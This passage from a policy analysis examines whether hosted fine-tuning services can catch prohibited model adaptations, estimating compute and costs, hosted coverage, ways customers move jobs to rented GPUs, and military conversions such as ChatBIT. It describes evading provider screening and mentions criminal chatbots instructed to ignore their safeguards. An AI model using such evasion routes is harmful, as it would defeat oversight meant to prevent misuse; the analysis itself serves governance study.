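where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and this takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations. The estimate leaves out smaller costs, such as the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. It also assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, which is not true of mixture-of-experts models.

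Tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × 32 billion × 10 million = 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one pass through the data in about 4,800 seconds, or 1.3 hours, and three passes in about four hours. That speed is realistic for a recent GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured between 5.5 and 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, apparently for each GPU, when training a model with 41 billion weights on B200s.

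Training an adapter takes somewhat less computation. Half of the computation in the backward pass carries information about the error from layer to layer, and the other half calculates the change to each weight. Adapter training can skip nearly all of the second half because the base model's weights stay fixed. The factor falls from 6 to a little over 4, and the run takes about 55 minutes. Adapter training also uses much less memory, so this job could fit on a single H200. Tuning all 32 billion weights by the usual methods would take several GPUs, and eight H200s, each working at the same speed, would finish in about ten minutes.

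Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The tuning run is about 50 million times smaller. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run at the threshold would take about 69 million GPU-hours, or 32,000 GPUs running for 90 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives a figure of about 60,000 Nvidia H100s for the same period, which implies roughly half the speed per GPU. A provider would almost certainly notice a rental of either size, but *SALUTE* took only 166 GPU-hours.

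Lowering the threshold would not help much. A limit of 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations would apply to anyone who kept one such GPU busy for 80 minutes, including customers only running a finished model. With that much computation, the 32-billion-weight model could process about 30 million tokens of ordinary use, since inference needs only the first two of the six operations.

A job's size does not reliably separate fine-tuning from small-scale pre-training either. Training a model with 125 million weights from scratch on 2.56 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same number as tuning the 32-billion-weight model. On the same GPU at the same speed, the two jobs would incur the same charge for processor time. The smaller model's weights would occupy a quarter of a gigabyte instead of 64 gigabytes, so memory use might help to tell the jobs apart. But training software also fills memory with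 the text it is processing and its intermediate results, and a provider would need to test how often that hid the difference.

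## How much adaptation passes through hosted services

Hosted services can reveal what GPU rental companies miss only if the fourth premise holds and enough of the relevant adaptation passes through the hosted services. No public census of fine-tuning runs appears to exist, and the partial counts are hard to combine because some cover customers, some published models and some text.

### Choosing what to count

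Calculating coverage, the hosted share of fine-tuning, requires a decision about how much each run should count:

coverage = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here hᵢ is 1 if run i went through a hosted service and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the run's weight. The formula gives the share of jobs if every run has a weight of 1, and the share of computing if each run is weighted by its GPU-hours. An inspector would give a weight of 1 to every run that a rule prohibits and 0 to the rest. The formula also works if i stands for customers or published models.

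In an invented example, the organisations in one country carry out 1,000 runs in a year, and 900 of them are hosted. Ten runs are prohibited, and only one of those is hosted. Hosted runs average 10 GPU-hours, and the others average 300. The hosted runs belong to 300 customers, and the rest belong to 60 organisations that never use a hosted service.

| What is counted (invented figures) | Hosted | Total | Coverage |
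|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Customers | 300 | 360 | 83% |
| GPU-hours | 9,000 | 39,000 | 23% |
| Prohibited runs | 1 | 10 | 10% |

If hosted services handled nearly all fine-tuning but only 10 percent of prohibited runs, an inspector who relied on the overall share would greatly overestimate how many prohibited runs providers could see. Providers would also have to recognise the prohibited runs they host. The AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested caught 56 percent of harmful jobs at its best reported setting. At that rate, hosted services would find about 6 percent of all prohibited runs if they handled 10 percent of them, and about 51 percent if they handled 90 percent.

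For a closed model, coverage is 100 percent unless someone steals the weights. The difficulty is with open-weight models.

### Customers and tokens

In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that "hundreds of customers" had put "trillions of tokens" through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The post called these Microsoft's most popular OpenAI models.

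Taken literally, the wording means fewer than 1,000 customers and at least two trillion tokens, or an average of more than two billion tokens each. Customers sent these tokens to finished models or received them in reply, over an unstated period. A company that tuned one model and had it answer millions of emails could account for a large part of the total, while one that tuned fifty models and abandoned them all would add almost nothing. The figure therefore gives a rough idea of how many customers Microsoft had for these two models, but not of how many jobs they ran or how many similar customers trained elsewhere.

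Hosted services' share of adaptation can depend heavily on whether it is measured in runs or training tokens. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, continued the pre-training of a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens. If 1,000 customers of hosted services each tuned a model on 10 million tokens in the same year, hosted services would account for 99.9 percent of these 1,001 runs but 4.8 percent of the training tokens.

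The second figure depends on whether continued pre-training counts as fine-tuning. It is further training of an existing model, but engineers often treat it as a separate stage, and excluding it would bring the figure back to 100 percent. A rule about military conversions would probably have to include it, since *SALUTE*, from a South Korean team, began with continued pre-training.

### Published models

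The largest public record of adaptation is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Many of the models are derivatives, which are made by altering an earlier model.

Constellation Research quotes the site's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, or about 1,300 to 1,500 a week. That weekly total exceeds the "hundreds" of customers Microsoft described, which suggests that much adaptation happens outside the big managed services. The comparison is only suggestive, because one Microsoft customer may run many jobs and many derivatives involve no training.

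One common way to modify a model is quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1. Of the eighteen models developers had made directly from it, five were fine-tuned and thirteen were quantised copies.

The totals also depend on who is counting. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may have counted derivatives on other websites or copies of copies.

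*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter definition of a derivative. It followed about 1,500 leading open language models and counted a derivative only if its uploader had tagged one of these as the parent and people had downloaded it more than five times. It excluded copies repackaged for personal computers. Even so, the report attributes a jump in the count in June 2024 mostly to spam.

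Under this definition, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. A hosted service that offered no Qwen models could therefore have produced at most 31 percent of new derivatives in February 2026.

The data gives no useful bound on how much adaptation passes through hosted services as a whole, because Hugging Face's standard tags identify a model's parent but not where it was trained. A customer could tune Qwen on Tinker, download the weights and upload them to Hugging Face, where the model could look just like one a student trained on their own GPU.

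Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of derivatives had documentation pages with wording such as "automatically generated", which they traced to the software libraries that people use for fine-tuning. This is weak evidence of training outside hosted services, because people who rent or own GPUs use such libraries. But a hosted provider may run the same libraries, and a customer can rewrite the page before uploading.

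Researchers could get a firmer upper limit by comparing each derivative's parent with the models that hosted services offered at the time. If no service offered the parent, the derivative was almost certainly made elsewhere. Researchers would need the services' past model lists, and they still wouldn't know whether any given derivative of a popular model was made on a hosted service.

What a study leaves out could also bias the answer. In their analysis of family trees, Laufer and colleagues apparently counted 191,072 links between parent models and fine-tuned children among 1.86 million models. They omitted adapters because people seldom build further models on them. That makes sense for studying descent, but Tinker produces only adapters, so a study of coverage that did the same would miss all of its output.

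Weighting models by downloads creates different problems. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had access to Hugging Face's internal download records for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6 percent of downloads. Automatic software tests also inflate download counts by repeatedly downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. A company can also download a model once and tune it a hundred times, as Lambert and Brand's discussion of local copies implies.

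A prohibited model might have three downloads on a model-sharing site, or might never appear there. A tuned GPT-4.1 would not appear because its weights stay with its host, and a company's private model would not appear either. A count of published models therefore misses closed-model tuning, all of which is hosted, and private tuning of open-weight models, an unknown share of which is done outside hosted services.

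### What companies and developers report

Surveys could in principle cover the private runs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of developers, conducted with the research firm SlashData, in which 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it does not seem to have tried to hide the use of closed models, given the 71 percent it reported.

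These answers concern use in general. Calculating a lower bound on coverage from them would require knowing how many people in each group fine-tune and how often.

When the survey asked about challenges, 18 percent of 1,411 respondents chose "difficulty fine-tuning or customising". The share ranged from 11 percent in East Asia outside Greater China to 22 percent in both South America and the region of Western Europe and Israel. This doesn't measure how many respondents fine-tune, because it leaves out those who do so easily and may include some who tried once and gave up. The answer also covers other kinds of customisation and doesn't distinguish hosted services from rented GPUs.

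*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that questions about fine-tuning were concentrated on smaller models, which need less hardware. This is consistent with many people tuning models on machines they control. But the discussions may overstate how common that is, since customers who upload a file to a managed service have fewer reasons to ask for help on Hugging Face.

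Lorica's account covers six companies: Thomson Reuters, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco, Reddit and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Reddit is the only one he describes as using a managed training service, Amazon's Nova Forge. Cursor built much of its own training infrastructure. This one-in-six share may understate how much adaptation passes through hosted services, because Lorica chose companies that customise models unusually deeply, and these are more likely than most to have their own training teams. His account offers little evidence about small fine-tuning jobs, such as a hospital uploading 200 example letters to Google.

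His account is more useful for showing what a low count of runs might miss. Cisco continued training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on billions of tokens about cybersecurity for its security products. Governments worried about AI-assisted hacking would want to know about runs like that, whoever carried them out. Thomson Reuters' model handles only 5 to 10 percent of the AI requests inside CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, so a count based on use would make a very large adaptation project look minor.

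### The runs a rule would prohibit

The most important count for detection is the number of prohibited fine-tuning runs, which also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody can list all of these runs, because some owners will have hidden theirs and most countries don't yet have a rule defining which runs to list.

Published military projects provide some evidence of the hosted share, but it is weak. The teams behind *SALUTE* and *EdgeRunner 20B* both ran the training software themselves, so neither project went through a hosted service. Even if the two were a random sample of military adaptations, that result would be consistent with a true hosted share as high as 78 percent. They are also unrepresentative, because both teams wanted to publish and neither had a ban to evade, so their choices are a poor guide to what people would do under a ban.

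If a ban were in force, investigators could estimate the share of prohibited models that come from hosted services by using violations discovered in other ways, such as through leaks or captured equipment. If they found 20 prohibited models and established that 2 had come from hosted services, the estimate would be 10 percent. Assuming the 20 were representative, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1 to 32 percent. The sample could overstate the true share, however, because careless organisations are easier to catch and may also be more likely to use a hosted service.

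### OpenAI leaves while others expand

Coverage also depends on what providers are willing to sell, and this changed a good deal during 2026. According to OpenAI, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations could no longer create jobs if they had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
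- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create jobs either.

OpenAI promised that customers could keep using tuned models until it retired the base models. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions, follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the tuned model for about a week, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using it longer.

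The timetable covers only self-serve jobs. OpenAI also had a programme for building custom models with selected organisations, and announced its expansion in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Outsiders could not easily count any future work of that kind, because it would be arranged privately.

Microsoft, by contrast, expanded its fine-tuning service. In April, Microsoft (2026) let customers train o4-mini from more than 13 of its cloud regions at lower prices. In May, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only to customers it approves. It had already added four open-weight models at its Ignite conference in late 2025 and said they were as easy to tune as OpenAI's models. AWS added open-weight models to the fine-tuning options in Bedrock and SageMaker AI in early 2026. Sawers (2026),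 in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that customers could still tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Bedrock.

| Service | Models that customers can tune | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5; Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 by approval; the OpenAI models only until Microsoft retires each one |
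| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Llama and other open-weight models | Selected versions |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Gemini | Selected versions |
| Tinker | Open-weight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, and Thinking Machines' own Inkling models | Adapters only |

The models available for tuning change quickly, so announcements about them can go out of date. Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026, so that option may already have ended. It planned to offer tuning of the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini until it retired the base models, and to keep the tuned versions running for a year after that. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on its own service on 11 December 2026, but Microsoft sets its retirement dates separately.

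All fine-tuning of OpenAI's closed models will still pass through a hosted service, but these changes affect who receives the data. After 6 January, a customer who wants to tune GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 will apparently have to use Microsoft. OpenAI will then depend on Microsoft to notice misuse of its models in training jobs that OpenAI used to inspect itself.

The changes may matter more for the balance between closed and open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and both are well behind its current models, which customers cannot tune on its self-serve service. Mozilla reported in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on an index of AI capability. A customer who wants the strongest model to adapt therefore has good reason to choose an open-weight one, even if they plan to start with a hosted service. They can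 also adapt an open-weight model without a host.

### Where OpenAI's customers went

A former OpenAI customer could have replaced fine-tuning with better prompts, moved to another host, or started training models independently. Moving to another host doesn't change the share of fine-tuning that goes through hosted services, while training independently lowers it. Switching to prompts removes the run from the count, so its effect on the share depends on which runs disappear.

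OpenAI gave its own reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company said newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and prompting was now cheaper and faster. As a result, it said, it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI could tell how much customers used the service, but it published no figures with the claim.

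Others guessed at different motives. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer suggested that the company wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought it might be short of GPUs. Neither offered evidence. A more helpful comment in the second thread was that customers could tune only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1. If OpenAI saw less demand, one reason may have been that it had stopped adding new models for customers to tune. This and OpenAI's own explanation could both be true.

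Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, and Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. Abdullin argued that fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with giving a good model the right information and tools. Voss thought that customers had split into a few companies with specialist teams, which were training more than ever on their own GPU clusters, and a majority that had stopped changing models and were improving the prompts, tools and tests around them. Both Arize and Tessl, the publisher of Sawers' article, sell products to the second group, so they have an interest in this account.

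The individual examples of each route do not show how many customers took it. Microsoft invited developers to bring their training data and existing OpenAI code to Foundry but did not report how many did. C3 AI found prompting inadequate for its own programming system. According to Lorica, leading models with agents and tools passed about 60 percent of the company's tests and took roughly two minutes to respond, so the company kept training its own models. 钛媒体's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权* reported in August that Harvey, an American legal-technology company with long-standing ties to OpenAI, had launched its first model of its own, trained from the open-weight Kimi K3. This was a move away from OpenAI, but Harvey may still have used a hosted service for the training.

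Reports about the wider market describe an early move towards open-weight models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that many businesses were experimenting with them but they remained far from the norm. A month later, *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that American companies well beyond Silicon Valley were adopting them to cut costs. Both articles are about which models companies run, and a company can run an open-weight model without fine-tuning it.

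If Voss is right, coverage could fall without any customer moving a run off a hosted service. In the invented country with 900 hosted runs and 100 others, if prompting replaced 600 of the hosted runs, all of them lawful, coverage by number of runs would drop from 90 to 75 percent, because only 300 of the remaining 400 would be hosted. Coverage of prohibited runs would still be one in ten.

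## How easily users can move to other means

The fifth premise of the argument for watching hosted services is that customers whose jobs are refused cannot readily run them elsewhere. Substitution means moving a fine-tuning run from a hosted service to some other method. Its difficulty depends on money, skill, time and how capable a model the customer has to give up.

| Alternative | Money | Skill and time | Capability lost | Who can still see the job |
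|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another host | About the same | Little, if both services accept the same commands | Any closed model the new host does not offer | The new host |
| A host in another country | About the same | Little, plus checks on payment, contracts and data law | Any closed model the new host does not offer | The new host, which may not answer to the first country's authorities |
| Rented GPUs | Less for small models, often more for large ones | The customer installs, runs and repairs the training software | All closed models | The landlord sees processor use but normally not the data |
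| Own hardware | A purchase, then electricity | The customer also maintains the machines | All closed models and, in practice, the largest open-weight ones | Nobody outside |
| Prompting a stronger model | Nothing up front, more for each answer | Very little | Behaviour that instructions and examples cannot produce | The model's host, which receives the prompts |

A customer who switches from tuning to prompting a closed model still shows a provider their examples, which are now in the prompt instead of a training file. The large cloud companies' rules on human review cover prompts more clearly than training files.

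### The price of one modest job

Suppose the library wants to tune Qwen3-8B, the eight-billion-weight model behind *SALUTE*, by training a low-rank adapter with three passes over 10 million tokens of old correspondence. Hosted services usually charge for every token processed. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) multiplies the dataset's size by the number of passes and adds any tokens used for validation. Without validation, the library would pay for 30 million tokens.

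Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training on Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens, so the job would cost $13.20 on Tinker. Together AI would charge about $14.40, based on the $0.48 rate that CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* recorded in May.

The library could instead rent Nvidia H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two prices for mid-October: $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in 36 advertised offers. Adapter training takes a little over four operations per weight per token, so the job needs roughly

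4 × 8 billion × 30 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that takes 40 minutes and costs $1.83. If the library spends another hour downloading the model, installing software and testing the result, the bill rises to $4.57. Even at Runpod's highest listed H100 rate, $4.39 an hour, the total would be $7.32.

Tinker therefore costs about three times as much as the GPU. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) puts the ratio at two to four for small models. Huynh wrote it for Beam, which sells GPU computing and benefits from the comparison, but the arithmetic supports the estimate. The difference is only $8.63, which is what nine minutes of extra work would cost for an engineer paid $60 an hour. Most honest customers with a job this small have no financial reason to leave a hosted service, and a customer whom the service has refused would barely notice the cost of leaving.

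A gaming card would also work. In early December, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live* listed cards with 24 gigabytes of memory from $0.16 an hour, and an RTX 3090 for $0.22. If the RTX 3090 ran at a sixteenth of the H100's speed, the job would take about 11 hours and cost $2.35. Someone who already owned one could run the job overnight.

For large models, a hosted service can cost less than running the model oneself. Tinker charges for a mixture-of-experts model by the fraction of its weights that each token uses, but anyone running the model has to hold all the weights in memory.

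| Model and size | 30 million tokens on Tinker | H100s needed | Their rent at $2.74 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights | $13.20 | 1 | $2.74 an hour |
| Inkling 2 Small, 594 billion | $45 | 16 | $44 an hour |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 2.8 trillion | $960 | 40 | $110 an hour |

The GPU counts assume one byte per weight, a tenth more memory for the adapter and intermediate results, and 80 gigabytes on each GPU. For the two larger models, they also assume that the customer rents whole machines of eight GPUs. For Inkling 2 Small, Tinker's price would cover about an hour on 16 GPUs. The training might take only minutes, but a customer who had never split a model across two machines would be very unlikely to get it working within the hour. For Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Tinker's price would cover almost nine hours. That could be enough for an experienced team, but a delay of a few hours would eliminate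 the saving.

GPUs can also be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rental prices had risen by 40 percent amid a rush for capacity. Such a shortage hardly affects someone who needs one card for an evening, but a customer who needs 40 cards at short notice might have to wait.

Prompting costs less at first. Suppose the library put 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples into every prompt and received 100 tokens in reply. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, GPT-6 Astra would cost 2.5 cents per email. The tuned Qwen3-8B needs no examples, so a 200-token email would cost about a hundredth of a cent at Tinker's rates. The library would recover the $13.20 after roughly 530 emails, or 1,900 with OpenAI's discount for repeated text. Tuning soon becomes cheaper for anyone sending messages in bulk, if the small model's answers are good enough.

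Open-weight models can sometimes replace closed ones at a lower price. mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, cites a June paper by Thinking Machines and the investment firm Bridgewater in which a tuned open-weight model beat leading closed models at a tenth of the price. Thinking Machines sells tuning, so the choice of task probably favoured tuning. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared untuned models and found that, at a given benchmark score, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost.

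### Weights and code that move

A customer who tunes an open-weight model on a hosted service can usually take the tuned model elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* says users can download their trained weights and run them with another provider. Together AI also returns an adapter file. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for Stanford researchers, recommends copying the file to one's own machines and loading it into vLLM or Ollama, two free programs for running models. A provider that allows this may see all of the training without seeing how the model is later used.

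How easily customers can move a tuned model away from Thinking Machines depends on whether the company has released the base model's weights. When it released Inkling on 15 July 2026, it published all 975 billion weights, so anyone with enough hardware could tune or run the model without the company. Inkling 2 Small started with closed weights, and the company said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that customers could download their tuned versions only once it had released those weights.

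Thinking Machines Lab's terms give it some control over how easily customers can leave. Customers can generally download weights, but not for the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. The company can also withhold features from customers in particular places. When a contract ends, it tries to keep stored data and weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. A customer expelled for misuse might therefore lose an adapter, but this is a minor setback if the customer still has the dataset and the adapter cost $13.20 to train.

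Users can move their training code almost as easily as their weights. Fireworks AI sells a training client compatible with Tinker's commands, and a free program called Twinkle lets users run a compatible server themselves. According to Twinkle's *Tinker Client*, existing Tinker training code can send its commands to a Twinkle server once the user adds a short setup step. In the published example, the server runs on the user's own computer and trains a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B. The user still has to supply a GPU and keep the server working. Twinkle can also publish the finished adapter on ModelScope, a model-sharing site run by Alibaba.

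AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* advertises "easy migration" because Bedrock accepts fine-tuning commands written for OpenAI. A former OpenAI customer could reuse much of the code for uploading files and starting jobs. For reinforcement fine-tuning, though, the customer would have to rewrite the grader as a Lambda function, the small AWS program described earlier, and choose between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. Because the base model would be different, the customer would also have to tune and test it from scratch.

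Honest customers need this portability because hosts keep withdrawing models. Thinking Machines retired Qwen3-32B and 18 other models on 12 June, while AWS lists Qwen3-32B for tuning on Bedrock. A business that depended on the model would have good reason to keep its own copy and code that worked elsewhere. Providers could make moving harder by restricting exports and using incompatible commands, but this would mostly hurt such businesses. It would not affect anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and never opened an account.

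### What is harder to replace

Closed models are the biggest obstacle to switching services. A customer can take the examples used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to another service, but not the model itself. Even if the customer copied the training program perfectly, they would have to start from a different model and accept whatever it did worse.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to move than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Fireworks AI's dedicated training service uses two sets of machines, one that trains the model and one that runs it. The customer's program saves the latest weights, loads them onto the second set, collects answers, scores them and sends them back for the next update. On rented GPUs, the customer has to build and repair this loop. If the second set falls behind, the model trains on answers from an outdated version, and the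 run may fail without an obvious error. According to Thinking Machines, Tinker's first users were researchers who already had experience with this kind of training and wanted to avoid managing GPUs, which suggests that the work is unpleasant even for people who know how to do it.

AI agents are making a lack of skill less of an obstacle to leaving hosted services. 智东西 described a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on its own. It wrote an evaluation, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the smaller model's prediction error on unseen data by about 15 percent. Thinking Machines chose the demonstration, and the model being trained was small enough for a gaming graphics card, so the result does not show that an agent could run reinforcement learning across 40 GPUs. But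 Inkling 2 Small is an open-weight model, so customers who lack the skill to leave a hosted service may soon be able to download an agent that does the work for them.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Customers who give up closed models lose less than they would have a few years ago. In Mozilla's September figure, mentioned earlier, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on a capability index. In November, Thinking Machines published a comparison on PMPP-Hard, a set of 69 tasks in writing fast GPU programs. Each model had ten hours and four independent attempts.

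| Model | Weights | Average tasks solved | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 63 | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 60.5 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 60 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 55.25 | 62 |

On this test the best open-weight model was 2.5 tasks behind the leader and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The test is narrow, and the gap is probably wider now because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models. Organisations that cannot use Chinese models have a weaker set to choose from. Inkling 2 Small, which according to 智东西 ranked first among open-weight models from outside China, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from its predecessor's 13.

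These comparisons also understate the loss for a user with little hardware. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so tuning it privately takes a cluster. A user with a single gaming card has to settle for a model hundreds of times smaller. The small gap between the best open and closed models therefore mainly benefits organisations that can afford a cluster or are willing to use a host.

The newest closed models are often unavailable for fine-tuning, so a customer who leaves a hosted service that tunes closed models may be able to start from a better base model than the one they gave up. They would then lose capability only compared with prompting the newest closed model.

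Developers of open-weight models use the same reasoning. In deciding whether to publish Inkling, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. After tests that included a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst capabilities, it concluded that the weights probably would not. The question is sensible for one company to ask about one model, but if every developer asks it, each release raises the baseline for the next. The open-weight models available to a customer refused by a hosted service then keep improving, although no single release seems to change much. Thinking Machines accepts that a finding of no added risk is not enough by itself to justify release.

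### Four users

Someone with no training in machine learning might want a model that writes threats to a former partner. Microsoft's screening would probably reject a training file of such messages. Renting a GPU for an evening would be cheap, but this person would have to choose a model, format the data and fix whatever went wrong. An AI assistant could help with most of that. Many people would still give up, but those who kept going could more easily use an open-weight model that someone else had already tuned to refuse less and put online, so blocking the fine-tuning job may not prevent the threats.

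A company can easily move to another way of training models, but it has little reason to do so to break the law. It can hire engineers and may already use several clouds, and if it runs thousands of jobs, a difference of a few dollars on each matters. But auditors, employees who might report it, and the risk of a court seizing its assets keep most companies within the rules wherever they train. The companies likely to move to avoid a provider's restrictions are those that think their work is lawful but are blocked by the provider's terms or an overcautious screen. A defence contractor could easily be in that position, and would probably rent GPUs and do the training itself.

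A criminal group that writes fraudulent emails can afford any of the options in the table, and probably has a member who can install software. It also has a reason to avoid hosted tuning even if nobody screens the data, because the training file would be evidence. It might not need to tune a model at all. The security company Cato Networks reported in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025) that two chatbots sold to criminals were existing models with instructions added to make them ignore their safeguards. Grok was a closed model reached through its developer's service, so the developer could have noticed the prompts, but monitoring fine-tuning jobs would not have detected either chatbot.

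A state military can easily afford to fine-tune models itself and has access to the necessary skills. It can buy hardware, run it on a closed network and spend months on reinforcement learning if it needs to. It would want to keep its data away from a foreign company anyway, so screening gives it little extra reason to train on its own hardware. By doing so it mainly loses access to the best closed models, which a government may be able to get by contract from developers in its own country or an ally's.

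### Military conversions on record

The best-known case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) that six researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Llama with 13 billion weights. They tuned it for dialogue and question answering on military subjects, to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. In their paper, they reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army used it.

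The dataset contained only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, told Reuters that this was a drop in the ocean and questioned what the team could have achieved with it. Her doubt about whether ChatBIT was a formidable military system is reasonable, but needing so little data also makes such a model easier for an army to make. If each record were 500 tokens long, training all 13 billion weights for three passes would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or eight hours on one H100. That would cost $22 at October's price, and the Chinese team would not have needed an H100.

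Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version tuned for military work. Meta could not have told from a download whether the model would be adapted for permitted American military use or prohibited Chinese military use.

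Later projects, such as *SALUTE* and *EdgeRunner 20B*, used newer models from several countries. At the October transaction price, *SALUTE*'s 166 GPU-hours would cost about $455 if they were H100 hours. The source of China's base models is also changing. Reuters reported in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) that Chinese military procurement notices were now naming DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used it. The notices suggest that the Chinese army no longer needs an American company to publish weights, although they do not establish that anyone fine-tuned the model.

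Defenders of hosted monitoring can argue that it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop armies. The effort of moving elsewhere still stops careless users, who are probably far more numerous, and anyone who needs a closed model has to use a service that the provider can monitor. A refused customer who moves elsewhere has already shown the provider the training file, which a company that only rents out hardware would never have received.

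The first part of this reply is plausible for the person writing threats, although no published study seems to have followed refused customers to see how many gave up. The military cases offer it little support. The ChatBIT team was careless in the relevant sense, since it named its base model in a public paper, but it did not need a hosted service. *SALUTE*'s team and EdgeRunner's had nothing to hide, and they did not use one either. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted a model that could work on equipment cut off from any network, which ruled out a closed model regardless of monitoring.

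The point about closed models is sound, but it applies to fewer military users than it may seem to. All the documented conversions began with an open-weight model, partly because researchers can publish more about such models and because a secret project on a closed model would be missing from the record. The military uses of Microsoft's cloud that Johansson and Riihonen examined relied on the models' ordinary abilities, so Microsoft could have observed only prompts. A provider that checked only fine-tuning jobs would have missed both these uses and ChatBIT, which Reuters found in an academic paper.

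## What provider records could prove under laws and agreements

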